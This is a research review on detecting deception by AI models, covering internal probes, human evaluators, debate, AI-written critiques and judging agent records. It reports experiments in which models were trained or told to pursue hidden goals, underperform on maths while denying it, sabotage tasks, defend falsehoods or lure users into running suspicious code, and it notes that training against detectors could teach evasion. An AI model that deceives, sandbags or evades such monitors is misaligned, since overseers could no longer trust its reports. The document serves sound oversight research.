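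The strongest results so far are from October 2026. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds, in which every lie contradicted something already in the conversation or a well-known fact. They tested them on models that were carrying out a user's task while secretly following instructions to do something else:

| Test set | Best probe (AUC) | Best second model reading the actions (AUC) |
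|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes were also much cheaper to run. But the comparison may favor them slightly, because providers blocked many of the requests to leading commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so those models did worse as readers than they might have.

The same probes did fairly well on lies that came from training, with a median AUC of 0.91 across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them Cooney's. It was much simpler, and worked equally well, to ask the model whether it had been truthful and measure how close it came to saying that it hadn't.

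The probe clearly failed on only one model, which Cooney and colleagues had trained to do badly on maths questions in English and to deny it. The AUC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model did not believe it had this goal when they asked. As evidence, they found that the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Yet Cooney's models of this type had reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Perhaps the belief is active only when there is maths to do. But if researchers can explain a probe's misses by saying that the model had no belief to detect, they need independent evidence of belief to show that the probe has failed.

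Another of their models promoted a fictional company to business customers only. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when talking to free users, the model may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. If so, an inspector who tested only the free version would have no lie to detect.

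### When one answer in a hundred is dishonest

Rare lies lower a detector's precision for models just as they do for people. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are dishonest, and that the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. For 10,000 answers:

| | Dishonest | Honest | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |

Precision is 95 out of 194, or 49%, so about half of the flags are wrong. With the corrected hit rate of 73.2%, precision would be about 43%. Reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching the last few lies does: a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise it from 49% to about 91%.

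Such flags may still be worth investigating, but the problem is worse for models that work through long tasks, because the detector checks every step. If the detector had a 1% false-alarm rate per step and its errors were independent, it would flag about 40% of honest 50-step tasks at least once. False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower this share, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also expect them to be a problem in practice.

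### The case for giving evaluators a detector

The argument for giving a detector to people who evaluate models has four premises:

1. People can't reliably tell by themselves whether a model is being honest.
2. A detector can.
3. People who have a detector will use it well.
4. Their verdicts will then be a better training signal.

If all four are true, training on these verdicts should make models more honest.

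**People do little better than chance by themselves.** In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots about a fictional crime. Both chatbots ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only one had permission to deceive them. Players picked the deceptive one in 56.6% of 415 games, when guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier was right 75.6% of the time, using answer length and how often the chatbots hedged, trailed off or asked a question back.

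These players could ask each chatbot only four questions and had nothing to check the answers against, whereas a professional evaluator can run a model's code or look up its sources. Such checks can show that an answer is false, but not that the model knew it was, and they don't help with claims the evaluator can't check, such as a model's denial of a hidden goal. A patient investigator might still set a trap like the French translation, so the premise is much more likely to hold for people who only read answers than for people who investigate them.

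Nobody can yet test a detector on the lies that matter most, those of a capable model that plans to hide its aims. This is the most serious reason to doubt that a detector can tell when an AI model is lying. According to Smith and colleagues, most available examples of model lies may be role-play, obedience or reflex. Cooney and colleagues add that the tests are partly circular, because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A test set therefore leaves out any lies that no known method can reveal.

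Cooney and colleagues reply that a detector could still be useful as one tool among several, even if it detects only something that tends to accompany lying. They think this modest hope is plausible, but that high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs are far out of reach. Hollinsworth's later results make the modest hope more plausible. Such a detector is good enough if a flag leads to an investigation, but it may not be good enough for training, which rewards whatever the detector measures. If an evaluator had relied on the probes that did not distinguish honesty from obedience, training could have taught the model to be obedient.

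Experiments on human lies give little reason to expect that people will use a detector well. The judges whom Loconte and colleagues tested did worse with a good detector's help than the detector did alone. But those judges had only the statement and the detector's verdict, and evaluators of AI models arguably have an advantage over them. An evaluator with a probe can often check whether a claim is true, while the probe indicates whether the model represents it as false. A false answer is probably a lie if the probe flags it, and more likely a mistake if it doesn't.

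This division of work fails when the evaluator can't check the claim, which is also when a detector would be most valuable. The evaluator then has only the detector's flag and a personal impression of the answer. Such impressions are poor evidence, so following the detector would usually be the best policy, but judges of human lies have often failed to do so.

**Detectors' verdicts will be a better training signal.** Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of being honest. False alarms are also a problem, though a smaller one in training than in an accusation. Half of the flags in the example above would punish honest answers, but a dishonest answer has a 95% chance of a penalty and an honest one has a 1% chance, so training still favors honesty, however rare lies are. If the false alarms fall at random, they should mostly add noise.

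Errors in these verdicts may not be random, though. If evaluators treat every answer changed under user pressure as dishonest, they may teach a model to be stubborn. Shapira and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from more credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Instructions that made models defer less to users also made them defer less to good sources. To reach better verdicts, evaluators would therefore have to distinguish giving in to pressure from learning something.

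### Would people hold back from accusing a model?

People seldom call another person's statement a lie. No known experiment tests whether they are equally reluctant to accuse an AI model. The festival game didn't test this, because every player had to choose one of the two chatbots. However, players accused a chatbot directly in 37% of the games, so many of them were not too polite to do so, at least in a game.

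The answer may depend on why people hold back from accusing others of lying. If they believe others by default, as truth-default theory holds, they could easily believe a fluent chatbot too. In *Deception detection in educational AI*, most of a very small group of Japanese middle-school students thought that a robot was telling the truth when it was deceiving them. If people hold back mainly to avoid hurting someone, they should be more willing to accuse a model than a person.

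Some people may also see an accusation against a machine as an accusation against its makers. In one of three scenarios in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 85% of participants attributed the deception to others as well as the robot, often whoever had programmed or directed it. An evaluator who works for the company that built the model might find that accusation harder to make.

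Researchers could show all judges the same statements, tell half that a person wrote them and half that a model did, and vary whether an accusation costs anyone money. Comparing the groups would show how much of the judges' reluctance to accuse comes from a habit of believing and how much from concern for the accused.

If only 1% of a model's answers are dishonest, some reluctance to accuse it would be useful. Von Schenk's unaided judges called about 19% of statements lies. Evaluators who accused the model that often would be wrong at least 18 times out of 19.

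## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI answers

An evaluator without a lie detector can still ask a second AI to check what the first one wrote. The second AI may give a verdict, an argument or evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each for the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The verdict is "accurate", with 95% confidence. The argument is that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. The evidence is a set of quotations from the web pages that give those figures. A reader can check a quotation without trusting the AI's reasoning, although the AI still chose what to quote.

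Most experiments of this kind test whether people notice errors, not lies. A lying model might produce falsehoods that are hard to check, so success at catching errors may not carry over to lies. Apparently none of the researchers told judges how often the assistant was right overall. In Lai and Tan's work, giving judges this figure for a detector strongly affected how they treated it.

### Quotations or verdicts?

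Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate, so the experiment tested the detection of errors. The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority.

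The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no assistant, got 75.1% right individually and 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the assistant reported a confidence of 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of people. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the assistant raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% limit using the same sentences. The same method would have failed for Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, who could not look anything up.

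The researchers then recruited ten new groups of about 72 people for the sentences on which the assistant was unsure. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output:

| Help | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
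| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | 64.9% | – | – |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy of 60.5%.)

People who saw the verdict and its reasons did very well when the assistant was right and much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Everyone who got help had read a warning that the assistant could make mistakes. Some also saw its confidence score, which was low for all these sentences, but still over-relied on the assistant. Offering a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work did not change how much people over-relied on it either.

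The evidence against verdicts is stronger than the evidence for quotations. Of the nine kinds of help compared with no help, only quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. If none of the nine worked, luck could still produce at least one result that strong up to about one time in five. When the researchers repeated the comparison with people who could earn the bonus, the gain fell from six points to three and a half and was no longer significant.

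The table also suggests that showing judges the verdict and reasons would help them more than showing quotations only if the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the assistant alone would be more accurate than a judge with either kind of help, so showing the verdict would be the best option only in the narrow range between those figures. This assumes that people's accuracy when shown right verdicts and when shown wrong ones would stay the same. The percentages are rough, since they come from hard sentences and one of them is an estimate.

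Practice reduced the benefit of quotations. Jain and colleagues report that dividing the work between the assistant and people who had quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, two points more than dividing it between the assistant and unaided people. But the unaided answers came from the first experiment, while the aided ones came from a later experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. In a final round, when both groups had more experience, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Experienced people who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, were less accurate on the 280 sentences than those who had no help (70.0% against 74.1%).

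### An advocate presented as a checker

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a language model read three articles about threatened animals and answered five questions on each, such as where the study took place. The researchers then had the model write plausible wrong answers, and mixed them in so that about 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. Each of 162 Americans judged 15 answers. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an explanation written by the model.

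Irons and colleagues report how often people were right and how often they accepted an answer. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *c* the share of wrong answers that they caught. Then

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*c*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *c*).

Solving these two equations for each group gives the last two columns:

| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Acceptance | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
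|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The three groups had similar overall accuracy, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who read an explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as people who read the paragraphs. They made up for most of this by rejecting hardly any right answers.

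The problem would be easy to miss in ordinary use, where errors may be rarer. If 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those given an explanation would be right about 95% of the time, those given the article 90% and those given the paragraphs 84%. A company that looked only at accuracy would choose the explanations, even though people would also be right 95% of the time if they accepted every answer without reading it.

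The instructions probably made the explanations more persuasive. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model that always defended the answer might have misled people even more often. The experiment does not show that all explanations are harmful, because an assistant that tried to find errors could well do better.

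People given the explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the article or paragraphs they were given. But they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the article. An explanation can therefore make people less critical of an answer even if they don't especially trust the explanation.

The paragraphs had a different weakness. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. This was mainly a problem for lists and summaries that drew on several parts of an article. For a short fact such as a location, people did about equally well with any of the three kinds of help.

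Both studies agree with an earlier one, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which compared AI explanations with retrieved passages and found that people relied too much on the AI. It also tested whether explanations that argue for and against a claim would solve the problem. According to Jain and colleagues, these explanations reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

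### When an adviser argues for a falsehood

Debate is a more elaborate way of presenting both sides, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that a falsehood is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. These experiments come closer to testing deception than the fact-checking studies do, because the adviser sometimes tries to make people believe something false, though only when instructed to.

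Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both arrangements with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 121 claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, answered before and after three rounds of discussion in which they could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Combining the results for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge gives:

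| Who argued | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, for the falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers, for opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

A single adviser helped judges more than a debate did when it argued for the truth, but when it argued for a falsehood, judges accepted the falsehood in 63% of sessions. By these figures, the single adviser would be the better choice only if it was honest more than about 70% of the time. That is a safe assumption for many ordinary questions, but less so when the evaluator is trying to find out whether the adviser is honest.

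Judges had some ability to recognise a good argument. When the single adviser contradicted them, judges who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 75% of sessions, but those who had started with the right answer still gave it up in 51%. This 24-point gap is much larger than the gap of about eight points among Schemmer's judges who saw highlighted words.

Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. There was no clear difference between the two arrangements for sceptical judges.

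Debate may have an advantage over a single adviser partly because judges in a debate know that one of the two advisers must be wrong, regardless of the arguments. A judge with a single adviser may not realise that it argues for the wrong answer half the time, much as Bhattacharya's uninformed judges overestimated a poor detector. Researchers could tell judges this beforehand and measure how much of debate's advantage remains.

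*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The share who chose the false statement fell from 58.7% before a debate to 42.4% after it. With a single adviser, it changed from 48.8% to 51.3%.

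The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below chance, at 41%, partly because the researchers had deliberately included people with false beliefs about the subject. If everyone had forgotten those beliefs and flipped a coin, accuracy would have risen to 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With groups that small, chance could explain both the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% and its lead over the single-adviser group's 48.8%.

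Combining several judges' answers after they had read a debate looks more promising. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve the judges' accuracy further. Unlike in many lie-detection experiments, confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

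Debate was less useful in Jain's experiment, where seeing opposing cases didn't make people over-rely on the AI but didn't help them improve either. People with quotations alone did significantly better. The debate had only one turn, the assistant had no training in arguing for both sides, and people were given twice as much text as in the next longest version. Many may have ignored it.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

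An AI can also write a critique, which points out particular flaws instead of arguing for an overall answer. A critique is an argument, but a good one points the reader to something they can check. OpenAI began testing critiques as an aid to evaluators in 2022. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an AI's answer describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Anyone who has the story can confirm this in seconds.

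Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. They found about 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques. Some of the summaries contained ordinary errors, and others were written by people to be deliberately misleading. The critiques also helped reviewers find 50% more of the intended flaws in the misleading summaries. This is one of the few tests of deliberate deception in this field, though the deceivers were human and the reviewers could compare the summaries with the original text.

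The same study gives a reason not to rely on critiques alone. Even large models seemed to have information about an answer's flaws that they did not express in their critiques. A model might detect that an answer was bad without being able to explain why, and an evaluator who accepted only checkable criticisms would then lose the information in the model's verdict.

Critiques can also be wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in computer code. To test for deliberate sabotage by a person, they paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. To test for unintentional errors, they used code with natural mistakes that other contractors had already found. Reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and usually spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

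ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir". The program checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get past this check by giving another folder a name that also begins with "safedir". A programmer can test that claim by creating such a folder. A critic can also invent a bug, and the reviewer may then reject good code, which is like accusing an honest person of lying.

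CriticGPT found many more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. A critic that makes more claims will usually find more real flaws and report more false ones, much like a lie detector with a lower cut-off. The researchers could adjust this balance by having the program generate several critiques and choose among them, with a larger or smaller reward for length. OpenAI calls this a precision-recall trade-off. Recall is the hit rate, here the share of real flaws that the critic finds.

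People who worked with CriticGPT improved on this trade-off. They received its comments as a draft and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and much more complete than those of people working alone. These reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

A hypothetical example shows how deleting comments can help. Suppose a set of programs contains 100 serious bugs. A critic that writes long reviews finds 80 of them and invents 60, while one that writes short reviews finds 50 and invents 20. A person who deletes half of the long reviews' comments at random will keep 40 real bugs and 30 invented ones, which is worse than the short reviews on both counts. But a person who tests the comments and deletes 60% of the invented bugs and 10% of the real ones will keep 72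 real bugs and 24 invented ones, which random deletion could not achieve.

Code reviewers could probably tell the two kinds of comment apart by running the program or looking up how a function works. Judges who overrule a lie detector usually have no comparable way to check.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison is biased in the critic's favour because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and because its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to be too harsh. Even so, reviewers judged that about three-quarters of its reports did not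 justify a much lower rating.

In 2024 it was unclear what balance between finding real flaws and inventing false ones would be best for training models. OpenAI later had to choose a balance for a working product, the automatic reviewer of AI-written code described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI put precision ahead of recall so that false alarms would not erode programmers' trust. The reviewer can search a whole project and run the code, which should help it check possible flaws before reporting them.

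By the end of 2025 the system was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, and OpenAI's own programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure is encouraging, but it comes from everyday use, not an experiment. Programmers may have changed code in response to a mistaken comment or ignored a correct one, and the figure doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports positive reactions to about 80% of reviews but warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

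### Judging whether an AI assistant is deceptive

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports the experiment closest to giving evaluators a lie detector. People read records of an AI assistant at work and answered the question "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" The 306 records came from three sources. In SHADE-Arena, an AI did an ordinary job, such as booking travel, while secretly trying to do something harmful. In Web of Lies, it defended wrong answers to factual questions. In Hidden Agenda, it posed as a friendly tutor and tried to get the user to click a suspicious link or run unknown code. In each case, researchers had instructed the AI to deceive.

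| Source | People's majority | GPT-5-mini | Always answering "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 42% | 58% | 67% |
| Web of Lies | 73% | 82% | 67% |
| Hidden Agenda | 83% | 82% | 64% |

(The last column uses all the records from each source, and the others use the 60% that the researchers set aside for testing.)

People scored just 42% on SHADE-Arena, where two-thirds of the records were deceptive. If they could not tell the deceptive records from the others, that score would mean they called only about a quarter of all the records suspicious, which would fit a truth bias towards AI models.

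But the labels may be part of the problem. The researchers counted a record as deceptive only if the AI completed its harmful task. An AI that tried and failed counted as innocent, so a judge who noticed the attempt and called it deceptive would have been marked wrong. Also, most of the text in Hidden Agenda's innocent records came from a different AI, GPT-4o-mini, which continued real conversations without the secret goal. Judges may have noticed the change of writer.

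For the records on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, some people also saw its two most likely answers, with a reason for each. On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a short case for each side, with the answer GPT-5-mini rated more likely shown first. Only 17 deception records in the test set had this help. People were right in 26 of 51 individual judgments (51%) without it and in 35 of 51 (69%) with it. GPT-5-mini's first answer was right on 14 of the 17 records (82%), so people would have done better to accept it every time. With so few records, neither comparison is reliable.

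The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people for help with those that were hard for GPT-5-mini. None of the resulting answers for the 17 deception records was correct. GPT-5-mini had split up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about the assistant's behaviour. In a conversation about gardening, for example, people got questions about gardening.

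On the deception records, GPT-5-mini's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 on a broader set of tasks). Jain's method of sending uncertain cases to people would therefore fail here. This is unfortunate because people and the model seemed to detect different things. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at detecting social manipulation and the model was better at detecting technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations.

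GPT-5-mini only read the records. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge a model's honesty better when they see the output of a probe, which reads the model's internal states. Such an experiment would need cases where other evidence showed that the model was lying.

An experiment could compare showing evaluators a detector's score alone with showing them the score and the evidence for it. For example, if a model claimed that a failed test had passed, the detector could display the log line recording the failure beside the claim. The evaluator could then check whether the detector was right, much as Jain's raters checked quotations. If a model denied having a secret goal, there might be no such line to display.
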